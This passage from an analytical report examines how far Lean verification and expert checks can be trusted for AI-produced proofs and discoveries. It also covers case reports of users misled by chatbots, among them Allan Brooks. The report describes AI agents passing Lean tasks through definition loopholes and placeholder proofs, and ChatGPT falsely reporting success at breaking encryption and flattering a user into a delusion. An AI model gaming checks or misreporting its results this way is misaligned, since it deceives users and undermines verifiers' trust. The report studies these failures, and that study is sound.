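On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. According to Buzzard, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. He counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive result but not the headline one.

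OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and had said only that the code accompanied the papers. But someone who saw a working Lean file beside a paper on a famous conjecture could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the conjecture. In mid-November Buzzard noted that nobody had yet systematically applied his tests to the collection, although he had no reason to expect failures.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors. About 55% of the papers had no code, so if code made no difference, three randomly chosen papers would all lack it about 17% of the time. If a single mistake caused all three withdrawals, they count as one event with a 55% chance. A better reason to expect fewer such errors in the formal proofs is that Lean's kernel checks each step, and a step with the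 wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before it.

Compiling is much weaker evidence when nobody applies the other tests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a group of AI agents working on 71 Lean tasks, in which 34 of the accepted solutions passed only by exploiting a loophole in a definition. It also cites an audit of 44 proofs that one model wrote and Lean compiled. The auditors rejected 19 of them (43%) for using a placeholder where part of the proof was missing. Neither shortcut requires any fault in Lean, and Buzzard's third and fourth tests would expose the placeholders.

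### The written proof beside the formal one

When a paper comes with a formal proof in Lean, Lean checks only that proof, not the paper's written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how far the two can differ. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the original expression equals 1, but the false factoring gives −1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof that used the right factors. Lean accepted that proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

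They found similar differences in a much larger case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a smooth flow can break down in a finite time if an outside force acts on it. The announcement included a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper controls how rapidly a certain quantity varies, using four more derivatives (rates of change) of the input than of the output. The closest results in the Lean code use five more, which makes them weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the one in the paper, by a different argument.

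Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim the paper is wrong. But people read papers partly to reuse their lemmas, and someone who used the four-derivative version in other work would be relying on a claim that no machine had checked.

They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully into formal language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer program can solve. That theorem covers every possible text, including deliberately awkward ones, so it doesn't show how often ordinary translations go wrong. The problem didn't arise for the Riemann proof because Alpöge published no written proof that the code could differ from.

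### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, both accepted the disproof, but it was false. It exploited a programming error in the kernel that would have let someone prove anything. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). At the time of writing, Lean's website still carried the claim that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness".

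The independent checker should have caught the false proof, and people disagree about why it didn't. DeMillo and Lipton blame blind spots that the two programs shared. De Moura, who created Lean, found two unrelated errors. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week earlier, so the false proof passed only an older version. De Moura's account is more convincing because he identifies both errors, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) supports it.

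Even when two checkers have unrelated errors, somebody who knows of a fault in each can build a proof that passes both every time. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's error.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared the extra check to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes, and nanoda caught all the mistakes the system found. Independent checking therefore helps, but the Collatz case shows that it can fail.

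### Checkers that are themselves proved sound

Lean's developers responded by fixing the errors, encouraging people to write more checkers, and proving that a checker could not accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the first checker with such a proof, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved sound under close human supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts is true in a version of ordinary set theory, as long as that set theory contains no contradictions. The proof covers both programming mistakes in the checker and possible faults in Lean's underlying logic.

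Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so an error in that kernel would matter only if the proof depended on it. A more practical worry is an error in the compiler, the program that turns con-leche's code into something a computer can run. To guard against this, the developers translated con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. The same compiler error is very unlikely to occur in both languages. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

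DeMillo and Lipton object that this only moves the need for trust somewhere else. A person who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system beneath that. They add that one undetected error in a shared library could undermine everything that depends on it, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. They are right that checking never reaches certainty. But they are wrong to list the AI's own reasoning among the things people have to trust, since the kernel checks the proof however the AI arrived at it. People can also rerun a corrected checker on every stored proof after an error comes to light, which they cannot do with human referees.

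Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had seen no AI agent try to exploit an error in Lean without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). The worry that a model would cheat the kernel unprompted therefore remained theoretical, although models already take the easier shortcuts through definitions and placeholders. Con-leche was ready by the time Alpöge released his proof, and the two communities used it the same week.

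### Whether an unreadable proof is an insight

The Riemann hypothesis is an insight under this report's definition because it is true, nobody knew that it was, and it covers infinitely many zeros that nobody has calculated. The dispute is about whether a result that nobody understands does what mathematicians want a proof to do.

De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. Mathematicians often take one another's results on trust, but a written proof lets anyone with enough training check the result without trusting anybody. Someone who hears that Lean accepted 17 million lines has only testimony to rely on. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman similarly says that he believes results Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

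Friedman is also concerned about what people lose when a machine checks proofs for them. He gives the example of the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. A person who doubts this and tries to picture a line that meets the circle at three points soon sees why it is impossible, and comes away with a better mental picture of lines and circles. A proof assistant checks a proof much more strictly than a sceptical person can, but its checking doesn't improve anyone's intuition.

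An appeal to authority can still be a good reason to believe something, as Hardwig argued about relativity. This authority is also unusually easy to test. Dozens of people repeated the compilation of the Riemann proof within a day, and eloquence could not have affected the result. The written proofs that De Toffoli and Duede prefer also depend on formal ones to some extent. As they acknowledge, the standard explanation of how an ordinary proof can establish its conclusion despite gaps and small mistakes is that somebody could in principle write it out in full, which Lean's users have actually done.

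DeMillo and Lipton have defended a more radical position since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that proof is a social process. On this view, people come to trust a theorem by reading it, criticising it, simplifying it and using its ideas elsewhere. A machine's verdict carries one bit of information, verified or not verified, and they put the value of an unreadable proof at effectively zero. They also point out that human attention is limited. A company can generate hundreds of papers overnight, but other people have to spend time working out which ones matter.

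The argument about attention is strong, and verification only partly answers it, because it removes the need to look for errors but doesn't identify what is worth reading. The claim about value goes too far. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and someone who needs one of them can now use it without that assumption. The single bit is also what a person wants when deciding whether to rely on an answer.

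Many leading mathematicians hold a view between these two. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They said that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. Their objection is to how companies use proofs, and it doesn't depend on doubting that the proofs are correct.

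Researchers who check their own work in Lean can end up fully confident in one result and still unsure of another. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) reports both reactions. One argument drew on material outside the researchers' expertise, and checking it in Lean gave them complete confidence in it. They also ran a technical construction they doubted through Lean, but afterwards "did not feel that we had a proof".

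### Truth first, understanding later

The alternative is to establish whether a result is true before trying to understand it. The Kepler conjecture is a precedent. Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work a team of referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. A formal proof, checked by computer, later resolved the remaining doubt.

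In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, tried something similar with his own recent work. He asked Lean users to check a theorem from his research with Dustin Clausen, in a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. He had spent much of 2019 on the proof and still had small doubts, partly because he suspected that nobody else had gone through the details. A team took about six months to confirm in Lean the part that worried him most. Wikipedia's *Lean (proof assistant)* also records this 2021 verification. The team finished checking the whole theorem in 2022. Scholze said the work also taught him what made the proof succeed, and the team found a simpler replacement for one of its ingredients.

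Scholze's experience shows that verification can lead to understanding, but he had written the proof himself, and people formalised it by hand, asking him questions as they went. They had to read the proof very carefully, which nobody does when an AI system finds and formalises a proof alone.

The Riemann proof is a harder test of this approach, and the first results are mixed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on 25 November a team at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. The theorem statements were unchanged, and six kernels accepted the new version the next day. Verification makes this kind of simplification much safer, because anyone who removes a step can rerun the kernel to check whether the proof still holds. But at 40 lines a page,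 the shorter version would still fill 1,900 pages, and shortening a proof doesn't necessarily make it possible for anyone to follow.

Rubinstein has also begun writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. Guides like this will need separate checks, because the kernels that confirmed the theorem and the code can't check a prose explanation of why the theorem is true, and an AI system could write one that is fluent but mistaken.

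## Case reports: empty breakthroughs that convinced people, and real ones that were ignored

Most people who believe that an AI system has helped them make a discovery can't verify it with a proof checker such as Lean, and have only a long conversation and a strong impression to go on. Case reports can describe in detail how such people became convinced, and sometimes what changed their minds. We can't use these reports to estimate how often this happens, because people who go public about a delusion aren't a random sample of chatbot users. We also can't use them to judge how reliable a check is, since a check that ended one person's false belief may have failed for others who never came forward.

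### Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He had not finished high school and had no history of mental illness. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics, powerful enough to break the encryption that protects the internet. Hill and Freedman (2025) told his story in the New York Times article *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*.

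According to the theory, "chronoarithmics", numbers can "emerge" and change over time. Terence Tao told the reporters that it mixed the precise technical meanings of words with looser ones. Much of it was close to pseudo-profound text, but the claim about encryption was definite and testable.

Brooks doubted the theory throughout and kept looking for ways to check it. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, adds that he consulted Google's chatbot Gemini twice, with opposite results. Before the second attempt, the theory seemed to have passed several checks:

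| What Brooks relied on | What happened | Why it was weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it always reassured him | He was asking the same adviser, which could draw on everything it had already told him |
| A practical test | ChatGPT wrote real programs to break encryption, made little progress, then reported success | The adviser was reporting its own result |
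| Friends' opinions | Several were enthusiastic | They had seen ChatGPT's claims and couldn't judge the mathematics |
| Experts' silence | ChatGPT said that nobody replied because the findings were so serious | Experts ignore most unsolicited claims |
| A second chatbot | Gemini said that if the theory worked, Brooks would be a modern-day Einstein | The praise was conditional on the theory being right |

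Someone can reason correctly from such reassurances and still go badly wrong. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot confirms true ideas three times as often as false ones, and that each confirmation is an independent judgment. Ten confirmations in a row would then raise the user's estimate of the probability that an idea is true from 1% to 99.8%. But if the chatbot confirms nearly everything, the estimate should stay near 1%. Milton reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found unwavering agreement in 86% of the chatbot's replies in one of Brooks's conversations, which had more than 200 messages. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that this kind of flattery can mislead even a perfectly rational user.

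A certificate, such as a message decoded without its key, would have settled the encryption claim. A mathematician at a US federal agency, the only expert who replied to Brooks, asked for proof. According to Milton, the mathematician also sent Brooks puzzles to crack, then stopped responding.

On 24 May Brooks tried Gemini again. He realised his earlier question had been leading, so he started a new chat, described the work as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "approaching 0%". Brooks spent half an hour passing messages between the two chatbots, until ChatGPT admitted it had made the whole thing up.

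When the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT and asked them to continue it, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. The models date from mid-2025 and the reporters supplied fewer than 20 messages each time, but the test suggests that starting fresh mattered more than switching to another company's chatbot. A new chat may not be a fresh start if the chatbot remembers earlier chats, as ChatGPT did by default.

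Gemini also judged the theory from a description of it and its supposed achievements, so it was probably relying largely on how rare such discoveries are. That was enough to get this case right, but it might have given the same answer about a real discovery that sounded equally unlikely.

### Other cases and attempts to count them

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to protect Europe from US tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians before entering a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving it, he had no symptoms and a full-time job. A method for predicting share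 prices is unusually easy to test by writing down the predictions and waiting, but someone in a severe manic episode may be unable to do even that.

Milton also tells of Joe Alary, who worked for five months on what a chatbot called a grand unified theory of physics and spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment. He stopped believing in it after he hired programmers to build on his work. They didn't need to understand physics to find that he had been overwriting each day's file with the next, and that what remained was only meaningless imitation code.

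*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them, including one who believed they had made discoveries in mathematics and physics. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so the figure doesn't show that these conversations were unusually sycophantic. It also excluded conversations without evidence of delusion, so it can't show how often long conversations lead to delusion.

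The Human Line Project, a support organisation where Brooks now works, has collected the most cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots* puts the total at almost 300, while Audience Intelligence cites a BBC report that puts it at 414. According to a March 2026 Guardian article quoted in Irish Tech News, the project's cases came from 22 countries and included 90 hospitalisations and 15 suicides. These figures cover every kind of AI-related delusion, including the belief that a chatbot is conscious, and nobody has published a separate count of false breakthroughs. They also leave out people who still believe in their discovery and see nothing to report.

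Measuring how often imaginary discoveries convince people requires a sample of ordinary conversations. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* quotes researchers who found severe "disempowerment" in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they note that this is still a large number of people. Disempowerment also covers much more than imaginary discoveries.

### Advice for people who think they have a breakthrough

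By September 2025 the pattern was common enough that a writer, eggsyntax, published a guide on the forum LessWrong, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*. It lists warning signs, including a long conversation in which a model confirms the discovery, no earlier peer-reviewed work by the user in the field, and words such as "quantum", "fractal" and "emergent". Another is the model telling the user that their doubts are a sign that the idea is sound. Brooks's case fits most of the list. But Liam Price had no published research either, and his proof was real, so the signs are a reason to check an idea but not to reject it.

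The guide recommends starting with a quick test:

1. Open a leading model that has never seen the idea, with memory and personalisation turned off.
2. Decide how much weight to give its answer before reading it.
3. Give it a document describing the work, without saying whose it is, and ask whether the work is valid and new. The suggested prompt mentions that some projects of this kind are real and that others have fooled their authors.
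4. If the answer is critical, don't take it back to the original model, which will probably explain the criticism away.

The second step matters because people can usually find a reason to dismiss an answer they don't want. A person might decide, for example, that after a negative verdict they will stop emailing experts until an experiment has succeeded. Brooks broke the fourth rule and still escaped, but only because he kept showing Gemini ChatGPT's replies.

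The guide's next step is to turn the idea into a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publish a prediction, and run an experiment that would show if the hypothesis were false. This is a much stronger test because neither model's assessment can affect the result. The guide exempts pure mathematics, which needs other checks.

The commenter Charlie Steiner objected that much good science doesn't work this way. Researchers may explore data without a hypothesis, build instruments, or find a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the current one. Steiner would instead ask whether the person knows the state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. In reply, eggsyntax agreed with most of this but worried that readers who had been fooled would take any exception as permission to skip the test.

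The rule is too narrow as a definition of science, because it would exclude some sound theoretical work. But it is sensible advice for someone whose idea is supported only by a chatbot's praise, since most such ideas are empty and a failed prediction is hard to explain away. Steiner's standard is fairer, but applying it takes expertise that people like Brooks don't have.

### A physics paper that passed peer review

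Experts can also disagree about whether an AI system's idea is any good. In 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu published *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* in *Physics Letters B*, and he says its main idea came from GPT-5. The paper examines whether nonlinear quantum theories are compatible with relativity. In these theories, unlike in ordinary quantum mechanics, the rule for how a system changes depends on the state it is in.

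Relativity allows many ways of dividing spacetime into successive moments, and predictions shouldn't depend on the choice. GPT-5 suggested turning this requirement into a test. If two places are so far apart that light couldn't travel between them in the time available, moving the present moment slightly forward at the first place and then at the second should give the same result as doing so in the opposite order.

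Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this tests for the wrong property. A theory is *nonlocal* if what happens at one place depends directly on conditions elsewhere. His examples fall into four groups:

| Kind of theory | Nonlinear? | Nonlocal? | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantum field theory | No | No | Yes |
| Linear theory with nonlocal terms | No | Yes | No |
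| Steven Weinberg's nonlinear theory | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nonlinear theory with nonlocal terms | Yes | Yes | No |

The result depends only on whether the theory is nonlocal. Weinberg's theory passes, although Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed about 35 years ago that it would allow faster-than-light signals.

Hsu's paper says that Weinberg's theory passes under the standard assumption that the order of operations at widely separated places makes no difference. It then argues that this assumption breaks down in nonlinear theories, so Weinberg's theory fails. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, attributes this argument to mistakes and offers a proof that the theory passes. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, thinks the argument is inconclusive and probably wrong.

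The critics disagree about what is right. Oppenheim says Weinberg's theory violates relativity and the test misses the violation. Diósi says the theory's equation satisfies this requirement of relativity, even though the theory allows faster-than-light effects. Kajuri likes GPT-5's idea and thinks the test may help rule out a newer nonlinear theory whose problems are less obvious. But he points to a 1990s result suggesting that the whole framework is ill-defined in realistic numbers of dimensions.

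Hsu has answered some of these criticisms. He replied to Kajuri that the 1990s result concerns large changes of slicing, whereas his own test uses only tiny ones. In a comment on Oppenheim's blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop*, he suggested that the new conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. He also said that the question deserves a closer look because physicists still propose such theories.

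The paper had passed an unusual number of checks. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu describes having one model propose each step and another verify it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max for the work, and added DeepSeek and Grok for the final checks. He then checked the paper himself, and the journal sent it to referees. When Oppenheim later asked three newer models to review it, none found the flaw without further prompting. Their eventual agreement with him is only weak evidence for his criticism, since models often accept a criticism once someone suggests it.

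An outsider should probably conclude that the paper's argument against Weinberg's theory fails, because three physicists have raised specific objections to it. Its value for other theories remains open. The outsider couldn't have learned either of these things from peer review. Hsu warns that non-experts who use AI in frontier research will produce large amounts of "subtly incorrect output", and this case suggests that experts can produce it too.

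Another AI result in physics was easier to check. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer to a problem four physicists were stuck on, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week going through the solution and checking the calculations by hand. They already knew what problem it had to solve, whereas much of the dispute over Hsu's paper is about which question its test answers.

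### Sokal and the Bogdanovs

Expert editors accepted empty work long before language models existed. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, arguing that quantum gravity had progressive political implications. He had filled it with deliberate nonsense and flattering references to the editors' views, and he revealed the hoax as soon as it appeared. The journal didn't use outside referees at the time, and the editors trusted a physicist on physics. Sokal himself said that little followed from the fact of publication, and the hoax involved only one article in one journal, with no comparison case.

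Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, twin brothers who presented science programmes on French television, got several papers about the origin of the universe past physicists and into physics journals in 2001 and 2002. Many physicists who read the papers later found strings of technical terms with no coherent argument, and the editors of *Classical and Quantum Gravity* said that the journal should not have published its Bogdanov paper. Rumours spread that the papers were a hoax like Sokal's, but the brothers insisted that the work was serious.

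Their papers also show how one weak check can be mistaken for two. Igor's examiners declined to give him a doctorate until he had published three papers in refereed journals. He published them and got the degree, so anyone who counted the doctorate and the papers as separate evidence was partly counting the same referees' judgment twice.

### Ramanujan's letter to Hardy

The opposite mistake nearly happened to Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with no degree. In 1912 an acquaintance sent some of his results to Micaiah Hill, a mathematician in London. One of them was

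1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12

Hill granted that Ramanujan had some ability but took his claim that 1 + 2 + 3 + ⋯ = −1/12 as a sign that he didn't understand infinite series. Ramanujan's result was real. The zeta function from the Riemann hypothesis gives a consistent way to assign values to such series, and it gives this one the value −1/12. But he stated the result as if it were an ordinary sum, which looked like a beginner's error because the total grows without limit.

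In January 1913 Ramanujan wrote to G. H. Hardy at Cambridge, enclosing about 120 results with almost no proofs. Two other Cambridge mathematicians, Henry Baker and Ernest Hobson, had reportedly returned similar letters without comment. Their silence was no more informative than the silence Brooks met. If experts ignore 99% of false claims from strangers and 95% of true ones, being ignored raises the odds that a claim is false by only about 4%.

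Hardy couldn't derive many of the results, but he later explained how he had judged them. Some he recognised as known theorems. Others looked provable, and he managed to prove a few, with more trouble than he expected. A third group defeated him completely. One of these was

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2π) ÷ (1 + e^(−4π) ÷ (1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) × e^(2π/5)

Hardy decided that such formulas had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. He also dismissed the possibility of fraud, because "great mathematicians are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill". This argument about base rates and likelihood ratios was a good one for a letter written in 1913.

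A formula's strangeness was evidence of its truth only because strangeness was so hard to fake. A language model can write pages of equally strange formulas in a few minutes, whether or not they are true, so strangeness isn't evidence when a model wrote the formula. Skilled frauds are also no longer rarer than great mathematicians, since anyone with a chatbot can produce the same impression.

Hardy's recognition of known theorems would also be weaker evidence if the results came from an AI model. Those theorems impressed him partly because Ramanujan had worked in isolation with few books, whereas a model may have learned them from its training data. Proving some of the harder results is still a good test if the judge chooses which ones, because an adviser could choose only those it knows to be correct.

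The strange formulas can also be tested without understanding them. On a calculator, both sides of the one above come to 0.998136. If someone had made up the right-hand side and its value could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it would match to six decimal places only about once in a million tries. A computer can check hundreds more digits. A match is strong evidence for a formula that its author committed to in advance, but weaker evidence for one that a machine picked out of millions because the numbers matched.

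A false claim can still pass numerical checks. Ramanujan's letter also claimed a formula for the number of primes below any given size, with an error that would always stay small. The formula is very accurate for numbers in the millions, so it would have passed any test Hardy could have done by hand. But the claim was false, and showing that the error can't stay small forever required the theory of the zeta function.
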